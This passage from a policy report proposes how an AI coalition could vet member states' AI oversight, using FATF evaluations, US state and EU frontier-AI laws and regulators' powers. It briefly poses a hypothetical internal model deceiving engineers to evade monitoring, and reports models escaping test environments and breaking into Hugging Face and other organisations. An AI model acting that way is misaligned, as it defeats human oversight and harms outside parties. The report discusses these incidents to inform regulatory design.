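After publishing an evaluation, FATF can raise a country's technical ratings when the country reports progress, but it does not always do so. In its follow-up to Belgium's 2015 evaluation, it raised the rating for the law against financing terrorism from largely compliant to compliant, but judged progress on seven other Recommendations insufficient (FATF, *Belgium’s progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing*). FATF may also put countries with the worst results on its grey list, a public list of jurisdictions under increased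 monitoring.

### How far results lag behind laws

FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (April 2022) covers the 120 jurisdictions that had completed the fourth round of evaluations by the end of 2021. The table gives the share of ratings in the top two grades of each scale.

| | Laws and institutions | Results |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 jurisdictions | 76% | 21% |
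| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of FATF's regional partner bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| Supervision (the first figure covers supervisors' legal powers) | 88% | 10% |
| Information on who really owns companies | 52% | 9% |

In its summary, FATF describes the 76% for laws as a share of countries, but in the note to its chart it describes an average across the ratings. The figure was 36% in 2012, so countries changed their laws a great deal in a decade. But FATF complains that many of them take a "tick box" approach to legislation without focusing on results. This is the best available evidence that countries commonly adopt laws only on paper, at least in a field where outsiders check the laws.

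The pass mark for results also isn't obviously stricter than the one for laws. A country passes on effectiveness with "moderate improvements needed", but "moderate shortcomings" in its law count as a fail. The two scales measure different things, so comparing their wording is weak evidence, but a stricter pass mark doesn't seem to explain the gap.

Sanctions show the gap between having powers and using them more directly. FATF compared the sanctions available to supervisors in 57 countries with the effect of those sanctions. About 23% of the countries had a wide range of sanctions, but only 7% had a wide range and used it with large effect.

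Part of the overall gap between laws and results comes from timing. FATF updated the technical ratings in follow-up reports but left the effectiveness ratings unchanged. On Recommendation 1, which requires countries to assess their risks and act on them, 75% had satisfactory laws after follow-up, compared with just over 50% originally. About a third of countries achieved the corresponding outcome, based on FATF's combined figures for members and other countries. The gap on this subject is therefore roughly 40 percentage points with the updated ratings and less than 20 with the original ones. Some of the countries that improved their laws may also have improved their results, but assessors had not yet re-evaluated those results.

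A coalition that rechecks an applicant's laws every year but its results once a decade would have the same problem. It would also fail to notice if a regulator that worked well during the visit later lost its budget or independence.

### What the current round changed

FATF started its fifth round of evaluations in 2024. The new cycle is to last six years, whereas earlier rounds took ten on average, according to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*. Assessors now concentrate more on a country's major risks, because supervisors and prosecutors can otherwise build an impressive record on easy cases. Assessors also pick priority measures, normally no more than two or three for each outcome, and the country has three years to carry them out.

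FATF also regrouped two of the outcomes by sector. In the fourth round, one outcome covered the supervision of all regulated businesses, from banks to estate agents, and another covered their conduct. Now the third outcome covers both supervision and conduct in finance, and the fourth covers both for lawyers, accountants, estate agents, casinos and similar businesses.

Belgium and Malaysia were the first FATF members to go through the new process. Belgium was compliant or largely compliant on 33 of the 40 Recommendations but received only a moderate rating on nine of the 11 outcomes, according to *FATF gives Belgium mixed review* (2025), a summary by ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists. FATF's president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, called for further action "to put policies into practice". Malaysia improved on both sets of ratings, according to RegTech Analyst's *Malaysia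 clears key FATF hurdles in 2025 AML review*, which drew on an account by Moody's.

By May 2026 five more reports had followed. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* includes these grades for the first six outcomes:

| | Risk and policy | International cooperation | Finance: supervision and conduct | Other businesses: supervision and conduct | Company ownership | Financial intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
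| Belgium (December 2025) | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Substantial |
| Malaysia (December 2025) | Substantial | Moderate | Substantial | Moderate | Moderate | Substantial |
| Serbia (December 2025) | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate | Substantial | Moderate |
| Latvia (February 2026) | High | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate | High | High |
| Austria (April 2026) | Moderate | Moderate | Substantial | Moderate | High | Moderate |
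| Italy (April 2026) | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate | Moderate | Substantial |
| Singapore (May 2026) | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate | Substantial |

Six of the seven countries did well on supervising finance, but only Singapore did well on supervising non-financial businesses, such as estate agents. In the fourth round, 10% of countries passed on supervision. Seven countries are too few to show that supervision has improved since then, and they are not a random sample. The fourth round also gave a single rating for both kinds of supervision, so some countries with good bank supervisors may have failed because their other supervisors were weak. FATF's 2022 report had already found a gap between the two. In a sample of evaluations, 60% of countries had financial supervisors with a strong understanding of risk, against 24% for supervisors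 of non-financial businesses.

An AI coalition could make the same mistake by giving a country's AI supervision a single overall rating. A regulator might closely supervise one frontier developer but hardly check the thousands of companies that use AI to screen job applicants. A combined rating would then understate how well it supervises the frontier developer, which matters most to the coalition. It would be more dangerous if a good record on ordinary uses of AI hid the absence of any control over the frontier developer.

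Belgium's results also show how hard it is to compare rounds. FATF's *Belgium's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2015) gave the country four substantial and seven moderate ratings. Ten years later, it received two substantial and nine moderate ratings, even though it had reformed its laws in between. The ratings alone cannot show whether Belgium's system got worse or FATF's demands increased.

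### Judgement, preparation and wealth

FATF acknowledges that effectiveness ratings rely on the assessors' judgement. Two competent teams could agree on every fact about a country and still disagree about whether it needs "moderate" or "major" improvements. FATF tries to limit this problem by making assessors explain their reasoning and telling them not to be unduly influenced by their own country's system. In a handout on the method, FATF claims that the structured framework ensures "a level of consistency".

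This modest claim can't be tested with FATF's published averages, because they don't show whether a second team would have rated the same country differently. A proper test would require two teams to rate the same country independently. A coalition could feasibly do this for its first few applicants. If the teams often differed by a full grade, the coalition would know not to make admission depend on a single grade.

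States also prepare for the visit. In a sample of 59 evaluations, FATF found that nearly two-thirds of countries had finished their risk assessment in the year before the assessors arrived. The Institute for Financial Integrity writes in the first part of its guide that regulators generally increase scrutiny and enforcement during an evaluation. The assessors may therefore see the system working better than it usually does.

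FATF sees some of this as a benefit, since it wants peer review to put pressure on governments. Its rules also reward last-minute work less on the effectiveness scale. A law that takes effect on the last day of the visit counts in full towards technical compliance, but it has not yet produced any results. FATF attributes some low effectiveness ratings to late risk assessments, which left governments no time to act on the findings. A burst of inspections in the preceding year is harder to discount. The coalition could ask for dated records covering several years and check whether activity jumped when the country applied, although a new AI regulator might not have records from earlier years.

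The 2022 figures give some support to the suspicion that ratings track national wealth. FATF's members, which account for about 85% of the world economy, did only slightly better than other countries on laws (85% against 73%) but three times as well on results (43% against 14%). Trained inspectors and working courts cost much more than copying a law.

This pattern has at least three possible explanations. Richer countries may really have better systems, in which case the ratings are correct. They may only be better at documenting what they do, which would be a serious flaw in a process where the country bears the burden of proof. Or they may have had more practice, since the countries doing their first risk assessment were mainly outside FATF's own membership. The averages are consistent with all three. In the first results of the current round, Latvia, Serbia and Malaysia each did better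 than the richer Belgium on the six outcomes in the table, so wealth is not decisive.

FATF says it applies one standard to every country. Assessors may cite weak courts or political instability to explain a poor result, but not to excuse it. This seems right for a coalition that shares model weights, because a thief can exploit a weak regulator whatever the reason for its weakness. But the reason should affect what the coalition offers next. A poor country with a willing government could receive training or let an international body monitor its developers. Neither would help much if the government wants its regulator to be weak.

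### Immediate Outcomes for AI oversight

A coalition could write outcomes for AI oversight in the same form as FATF's. The four in this table are illustrations written for this report, and no government or organisation has adopted them.

| Outcome | Evidence for a high rating | Evidence for a low rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervision.** The regulator knows who develops frontier models in the country, including state bodies, and supervises them according to risk. | Its list of developers matches independent data on chip purchases and large data centres. It can point to developers that changed their practice after an inspection. | It learns about new developers from the press. It relies on what developers choose to tell it, or has no access to a defence ministry's laboratory. |
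| **Testing and restraint.** Developers test models for dangerous capabilities in time to act on the results, and restrict models when the results require it. | Outside experts have repeated some of the tests and got similar results. Dated records show a developer delaying or restricting a model because of a test. | Developers finish their tests after release, or loosen a limit just before a model would exceed it. The regulator sees only summaries. |
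| **Custody.** Model weights and advanced chips stay with the organisations authorised to hold them. | Surprise checks account for the chips. Developers hire experts to try to steal the weights, and fix the weaknesses they find. | Nobody has counted the chips since they entered the country. Known breaches had no consequences. |
| **Incidents.** Developers report serious incidents and near misses quickly, and the regulator acts on the reports. | Reports include near misses that outsiders would not have discovered. The regulator warns other developers and checks that they respond. | The public hears about incidents before the regulator does. The regulator files reports without following them up. |

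Each outcome would need core questions like those for bank supervision. For testing and restraint, assessors could ask how well developers understand what their models might do, how well the tests would reveal it, who decides what happens after a bad result, and whether the regulator has demonstrably changed any such decision. FATF warns that a country can miss an outcome because one stage fails, even if the others work. Similarly, excellent tests would achieve little if a chief executive could ignore the results.

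AI oversight will also produce much less data than financial supervision. A financial supervisor may have hundreds of inspections, while an AI regulator might oversee two developers that release a few major models a year. Percentages would be meaningless, so assessors would have to study individual cases closely. FATF already tells its assessors that judging effectiveness is not a statistical exercise, but they have plenty of cases to choose from. An AI regulator could present its one success as typical, so the coalition should insist on a full list of models and incidents and choose the cases itself.

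Some applicants will have no cases, either because their regulator is new or because no one in the country trains frontier models. They would fail under FATF's rule on missing evidence. That is too harsh for a state that has had nothing to regulate, but passing it would be reckless. The coalition could add a fifth rating, "untested", for applicants that open their files but have little in them, and keep "low" for those that have a bad record or refuse to show it. An untested state could start with supervised online access while it builds a record.

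FATF's timetable would also need to change for AI oversight. Ten months passed between the visit to Belgium and the published report, and even the new cycle leaves six years between evaluations. Bank supervision changes slowly enough for that schedule, but a frontier developer can release several generations of models in six years, and tests that satisfied assessors on the first visit may miss dangerous capabilities in later models.

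## Reviewing the applicant's AI laws

Most of an applicant's AI laws are public, so reviewers can read them before they visit the country. A regulator can seldom enforce a duty that the law leaves out, so a missing clause is a reliable sign of weakness.

Reviewers should make an inventory before they study the country's best-known statute. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this. The reviewer sets a cut-off date and lists every official instrument the government had adopted by then, including statutes, regulations, executive orders and guidance, with the legal status of each. The reviewer closes the list before scoring anything so that no one can add a favourable document after seeing a poor result.

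For each protection the coalition needs, the reviewer finds the clause that provides it and checks whom it binds, what triggers it, who can enforce it and what it leaves out. The definitions often matter more than the duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state's frontier AI law, applies to any "person" who trains a large enough model, and defines a person as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental group. A government laboratory could therefore train the same model without being covered.

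### Six functions for a minimum list

The coalition could require each applicant's law to perform six functions and let the applicant choose how. This illustrative list is based on the risks of sharing models and chips, and no coalition has adopted it.

The law should cover every frontier developer in the country, including government laboratories and companies that only use their models internally. Even a model that is never released can be stolen or used to build a more dangerous one. California and New York partly cover internal use. Developers there don't have to publish a report on a new model until they make it available to outsiders, but large developers must send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer in California can change that schedule by telling the regulator about a reasonable alternative,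 while one in New York needs the regulator's agreement.

Developers should have to assess a model's risks before release, early enough for someone to act on the results. California and New York let a large developer publish the summary of its assessment on the day it releases the model. Officials might therefore first read about a danger when the public can already use the model.

Developers should have to report serious incidents, because they usually know about them long before anyone else. Other coalition members may be running the same model and need a warning.

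Some public authority needs the power to halt a training run, a release or the use of a model, because fines come too late if a developer refuses to stop. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that California's SB 53 has no "kill switch" requirement, which usually means that developers must be able to shut down their own models. SB 53 also gives no regulator the power to order a shutdown. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that the governor vetoed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. New York will forbid large developers to operate without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of the model.

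Penalties have to matter to a large firm. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, caps them at $1 million per violation. They apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which take in $1 million in less than 18 hours. New York's original bill allowed up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports, but the final version allows $1 million and $3 million. A company that expects to earn more than the fine by releasing a model two weeks early might accept the fine, although it would also have to consider the bad publicity.

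The revenue test creates another gap. New York originally defined large developers by their use of computing power, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment switched to revenue. A well-funded company that has trained a frontier model but earns little must still report incidents in both states, though the penalty clauses for failing to report apply only to large developers.

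Finally, the law should protect employees who report dangers. SB 53 bars a developer from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. If a covered employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and a coalition would want an applicant's law to protect reports to the coalition's inspectors as well.

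### Seven regimes against the list

The table compares seven regimes as they stood in November 2026, with computing thresholds given in training operations.

| | Start | Who is covered | Risk assessment | Incident reports | Power to halt | Maximum penalty | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model duties August 2025; fines on model developers August 2026 | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Required above that threshold | "Without undue delay" above that threshold | Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | EU whistleblower law applies |
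| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations; many duties only above $500 million revenue | Summary due by release | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people | None | $1 million per violation | Protects staff who handle incident risk |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California, but excludes government bodies | Summary due by release | 72 hours, or 24 hours | None based on a model's danger | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the Act |
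| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits 2028 | Close to California and New York | Summary required | 72 hours, or 24 hours | None in LegiScan's summary | $1 million, then $3 million | Protects staff who raise safety concerns |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | "High-performance" AI from 10^26 operations; "high-impact" uses separately | Safety measures for high-performance AI | No fixed deadline | Ministry can order a violation stopped | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None in the Act |
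| Japan AI Promotion Act | 1 September 2025 | No computing threshold | None required | None required | None | None | None in the Act |
| China's generative AI measures | 15 August 2023 | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Security assessment for services that could influence or mobilise the public | No fixed deadline | Authorities can suspend a service | Set mostly by other laws | None in the measures |

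The EU's threshold and maximum fine come from Articles 51 and 101 of the Act as adopted in 2024. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the reporting deadlines, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalties, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the bill.

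None of the seven performs all six functions. The EU comes closest because it can withdraw models and its fines increase with a company's revenue. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. But the EU's model duties generally depend on a developer placing a model on the market, so they are poorly suited to a laboratory that never does.

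The Illinois law requires independent safety audits of frontier models, which the other two American laws do not. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require them.

Japan's government can request information, issue guidance and publicly name companies that do not comply, but it cannot fine them under the Act. This approach might work where companies fear official disapproval, but the coalition would need evidence that it does. China has binding rules and can suspend a service, but its generative AI measures do not cover models that are only researched or used internally and never offered to the public.

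### When different deadlines give the same protection

California gives developers five times as long as New York to report most incidents. Whether this matters depends on what the coalition needs the reports for.

All three American laws require a report within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In California and New York the report goes to whichever authority suits the incident, which may be the police, but the three laws give the same protection.

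The laws differ when the danger is less immediate. Suppose engineers notice odd records from an internal model on day 1. By day 4, they have good reason to believe the model has been deceiving them to evade their monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An internal inquiry confirms this on day 14. California and New York both classify such deception as a critical safety incident, even if nobody has been hurt.

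| | When the clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Day 4, when the developer has a reasonable belief | Day 7 |
| California, strict reading | Day 4, if that counts as "discovering" the incident | Day 19 |
| California, lenient reading | Day 14, if discovery means confirmation | Day 29 |

SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", so the difference could be anywhere from 12 to 22 days. New York's wording is also ambiguous. It starts the 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred "or" from a reasonable belief, and a developer might argue for the later date, which would make its report due on day 17.

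The 12-day delay does little harm if the coalition only wants to learn from past incidents, but it is a long time if several members are running copies of the same deceptive model. A reviewer could reasonably find the two deadlines equivalent for an applicant that would receive only supervised online access, which the coalition can monitor itself, but not for one that would receive model weights.

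The scope of a reporting rule can matter more than its deadline. In both states, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so that clause does not require a developer to report a theft that has killed or injured no one. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights. For a coalition that shares weights, the EU's five-day deadline would give better protection than the states' deadlines of 72 hours and 15 days, provided the developer had signed the code.

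A reporting rule that doesn't specify a number of hours or days could also be good enough. The EU Act's "without undue delay" might work like a 72-hour limit if the regulator had told developers to report within 72 hours and had penalised late reports. An applicant could even have no deadline if its regulator had continuous access to developers' incident records.

California and New York already have a small equivalence test. Each lets its regulator accept a federal reporting rule that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer that chooses the federal route must declare it, and a breach of the federal rule then counts as a breach of state law. New York also requires copies of the reports. In both states the regulator must withdraw its acceptance if the federal rule no longer qualifies. The coalition could copy this arrangement and assess an applicant's laws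 one function at a time. It would have to define "substantially equivalent", though, because neither state does.

### Clauses that make a law look stronger than it is

Some duties depend on rules that nobody has written yet. The EU's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring need technical standards, and Regulation 2026/1744 postponed several of these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services has the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A reviewer should count a duty only once it binds developers and they can comply without waiting for another document.

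Fines may also start later than the duties they enforce. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied a year before the Commission could fine the models' developers. South Korea's government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year of its Act. A new regulator and the companies it oversees may need this time, but a ministry can extend a delay it announced more easily than one written into the statute. The coalition should therefore ask for the delay's end date to be fixed in law.

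National security exemptions can put the most sensitive developers outside an AI law. The EU Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A government department could therefore use a contract to release a private developer from part of the law. Reviewers should ask whether the applicant's government will show the coalition, in confidence, the rules for exempt work.

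A computing threshold can be so high that it covers no domestic developer. Prabhakar and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said it used 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. An H800 can theoretically perform about 2×10^15 operations a second. Even if the chips had run at that speed throughout, training would have taken about 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold in California, New York and South Korea. By mid-2026, independent assessors estimated that the leading Chinese systems were about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models. Newer models may well exceed the threshold, but a country could have a capable developer and a strict-looking law that doesn't apply to that developer.

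Reviewers can detect this by asking the applicant to name every developer its law currently covers. If there are none, they should check who can change the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions in the state's law every year, starting by January 2027, but the updates take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

Federal systems raise a different problem, because the government that applies may not be the one that made the rules. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and the three frontier laws in the table are state laws. The federal government cannot promise that California will keep its law, SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it. According to IAPP, the federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. A coalition could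 count state laws if they cover every frontier developer in the country, but it should require the federal government to commit to leaving them in place or replacing them with equivalent rules.

### Scoring a country's whole set of rules

Prabhakar and colleagues have developed a way to score national AI policy as a dated portfolio of official instruments. They divide the assessment into five categories: risk governance and safety, effectiveness and feasibility, scope, user rights, and socioeconomic impact. These contain 25 criteria, each divided into sub-criteria that an evaluator scores from 1 to 5:

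1. A defined search finds no relevant provision.
2. The portfolio acknowledges the issue but makes no specific commitment.
3. It contains a concrete provision with incomplete scope or authority.
4. It contains clear provisions that cover the main points.
5. It covers the points in detail, including who is responsible and what procedure they follow.

Each sub-criterion also has its own score descriptions. On independent audits, for example, a portfolio scores 2 if it encourages them, 3 if it requires them for some high-risk uses, and 5 if it requires them for all high-risk uses and strongly encourages them elsewhere. Evaluators must cite the provision behind each score. If they can't tell whether a provision exists, perhaps because they have no reliable translation, they mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. Under FATF's burden of proof, the missing evidence would count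 against the country. The coalition could use "not scorable" on a first reading, then apply FATF's rule if the applicant still didn't supply the document.

Prabhakar and colleagues compare AI policy in China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU as it stood on 15 August 2026, but have not yet published full scores. Their one scoring example is for legal force. If the portfolios contained only the named AI instruments, the EU and South Korea would score 5 for their binding statutes, and Singapore would score 2 for its detailed but voluntary framework. They describe the other differences in words. The United States spreads federal policy across executive action and existing agencies, while the United Kingdom asks regulators in each sector to apply common principles. Japan and Singapore rely more on guidance, India combines development programmes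 with data protection law, and China's rules are spread over several instruments.

The overall score would be a poor basis for admission. All categories have equal weight in the total, as do the criteria within each category and the sub-criteria within each criterion. Legal force is one of at least four sub-criteria under enforceability, which is one of six criteria in its category, so legal force makes up at most 1/120 of the total. Raising a country's legal force score from Singapore's 2 to the EU's 5 would add at most 0.025 points to its overall score on a five-point scale. The category that includes support for innovation and economic growth has the same weight as safety.

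Prabhakar and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They advise readers to start with the category results, and they allow other weights if evaluators declare and justify them beforehand. But changing the weights would still let high scores elsewhere make up for a missing power to halt. A coalition would do better to set a minimum score for each of its six functions and ignore the total. It would also have to change the default scope, which excludes state and provincial laws and so would leave out every American law in the table.

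They also say the framework evaluates what a portfolio provides "on paper" and does not estimate how well it is enforced. Even its "effectiveness and feasibility" category measures whether a policy is ready to implement, so it isn't comparable with FATF's effectiveness ratings. Written commitments are easier to score than informal practice, so evaluators may underrate a capable institution that publishes few rules. No one has tested whether independent evaluators would agree on the scores. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend having several people score each country separately and measuring their agreement before they discuss their scores.

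### Founders that would fail their own test

Some of the coalition's likely founders would fail this review. In January 2025 the United States revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required some developers to report training and safety information. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes a later voluntary accord between President Trump and six technology companies that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No regulator can compel a company to keep such a promise or halt a model if the company breaks it.

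The United Kingdom has an AI Security Institute that studies and tests advanced systems, but no frontier AI law or general AI regulator. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive bill and a single regulator.

An applicant could fairly ask why it needs a power that the governments reviewing it lack. For example, if the United States and the United Kingdom founded the coalition and the EU applied, two governments without a national frontier AI statute would be judging a bloc that has one.

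If the founders were exempt from the test, it wouldn't cover oversight of the developers likely to have the most dangerous models. The exemption would also repeat the flaw that Trager and colleagues saw in nuclear inspections, which leave out the states that most need watching. The founders might answer that they already know one another's developers, since they may share intelligence and have staff in the same joint project, but that knowledge doesn't give anyone the power to stop a developer.

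They could instead lower the standard until every founder passes. This would be consistent, but voluntary promises would then be enough for everyone, and the review would no longer protect the models and chips the coalition shares.

A better answer is to count other binding means, such as contracts that developers must sign before they receive the coalition's models or computing power. These could include inspections, reporting deadlines, large financial penalties and a right to cut off access. Essential equivalence allows different means if they are effective, and a contract can be enforced even where no statute exists. The terms of the American accord could be a starting point. However, contracts would bind only companies that want what the coalition offers, so a developer with its own chips could refuse to sign. They would also give little protection to employees of companies that don't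 sign.

The founders could also admit that they fall short and give themselves a deadline to legislate. Applicants would have reason to doubt that the deadline would be enforced, since the other members would hesitate to suspend the country that supplies most of the models. A founder that missed the deadline could automatically lose its vote on new applicants, a milder penalty than expulsion and so easier to carry out.

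FATF's experience suggests that imperfect members can judge others. Its members evaluate other countries even though many get poor ratings for their own results, and FATF publishes those ratings too. The coalition could likewise review its founders and publish the results before it accepts an application. Contracts could cover the gaps until the founders change their laws.

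## Reviewing the regulator's powers, independence and record

After reading the applicant's AI laws, reviewers need to ask what its regulator may do, who can stop it, whether it has the staff and equipment it needs, and what it has done so far.

The EU's AI Office is currently the most informative case. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, and it has had enforcement powers over them only since 2 August 2026.

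### Regulators and testing institutes

Reviewers should start by finding the body that can give orders to developers, which may not be the country's best-known AI body. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models, but neither can compel a developer to hand over a model or postpone a release. They test unreleased models with the developer's permission, which the developer can withdraw.

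The institutes' findings can still be valuable. CAISI published one of the assessments that Prabhakar and colleagues cite on the gap between Chinese and American models, and any institute can test a model whose weights are public without the developer's permission. But an alarming result about an unreleased model protects people only if someone can act on it. The coalition should count an institute as part of an applicant's technical capacity, and should ask for any written arrangement under which the institute's findings reach an official with legal powers.

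### Power over developers

A regulator should be able to demand documents, test models, enter premises and stop a release. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the AI Office's powers escalate. The Office can request information, evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, and then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model.

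Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials testing a model can ask for access to its weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and can inspect and change the system's state while they use it. Their access can match that of the developer's employees. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record their tests, since a developer that knew the test questions could prepare the model for them. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

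Developers have reasons to resist such access. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, argued in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) that officials should normally test a model through its online interface, because deeper access could expose trade secrets. The final rules still allow deeper access, but it must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

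The Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, in urgent cases where there is prima facie evidence of an infringement. A coalition should look for a similar emergency power in an applicant's law, because ordinary proceedings are slow. In the EU, for example, a developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

The EU AI Office's power to enter premises is less certain. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that this year's amendments to the AI Act let the office carry out on-site inspections, but it describes them alongside the office's supervision of AI systems, the products that companies build on models. Reviewers of the EU would want written confirmation that inspectors could also enter buildings where developers train models.

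The regulator's powers also have to cover the stage at which the danger arises. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that it was unclear whether the EU AI Act could be enforced over the Hugging Face breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt.

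A good argument against the exemption is that Article 55 of the Act, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points out, obliges developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development. But if the exemption prevails, the AI Office could have the right to inspect a model's weights but no case against a developer whose unreleased model attacks someone.

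### Independence from ministers and industry

Reviewers should find out who appoints and dismisses the regulator's head, who sets its budget, and whether the ministry that oversees it also promotes the AI industry. Until 2012, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima accident concluded that the industry had captured its regulator.

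The EU's AI Office would do badly on a strict test of independence. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* explains that the office sits inside the European Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology. OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) describes a mandate broader than enforcement, which makes the office the EU's main institutional voice on AI policy. The Commission lists among the office's tasks drawing up codes of practice with leading developers, the same companies the office has to police. The office takes instructions from its superiors, so it would probably fail the independence test that the Article 29 Working Party set for foreign data protection authorities.

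The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so a member state cannot simply order the Commission to spare a company it favours. Pressure from outside the EU is harder to rule out. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

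A government can also weaken a regulator by leaving a post empty. The AI Office's safety unit, which supervises the most advanced models, had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The office's director ran the unit in the meantime, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which drew on reporting by Politico. The cause may have been innocent, such as difficulty in hiring, but the unit was preparing for enforcement throughout.

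Fixed terms, dismissal only for misconduct and a budget set several years ahead make it harder for the government to interfere with the regulator. To see whether these protections work, reviewers could ask for every case in the past three years in which superiors rejected a staff recommendation to act against a developer, along with the reasons. They could also look for a decision that hurt a company the government wanted to succeed, which would be better evidence of independence than a clause declaring it.

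### Staff, pay, computing power and access

A regulator's total headcount can overstate how many people supervise frontier developers. The Law Society of Ireland reported in *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* that the Commission planned in 2024 to employ more than 140 people in the AI Office. The office has reached that figure, but many of those people do other work.

| Group of staff | Number in 2026 | Source |
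|---|---|---|
| Whole AI Office | More than 140 | Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, in a parliamentary answer |
| Regulation and safety units together | 71 | Politis |
| Safety unit | 36 or 37 in July; "over 40" in Virkkunen's answer | Press reports; Virkkunen |

Most of the safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity, according to an answer from Virkkunen that Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 staff, while tportal gives 37. The Commission expects about 40 more posts across the two units during 2027.

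Critics want the EU AI Office to have many more staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Pour Demain and Voss both want stronger enforcement, and their figures are judgements, so a coalition shouldn't adopt either as a minimum.

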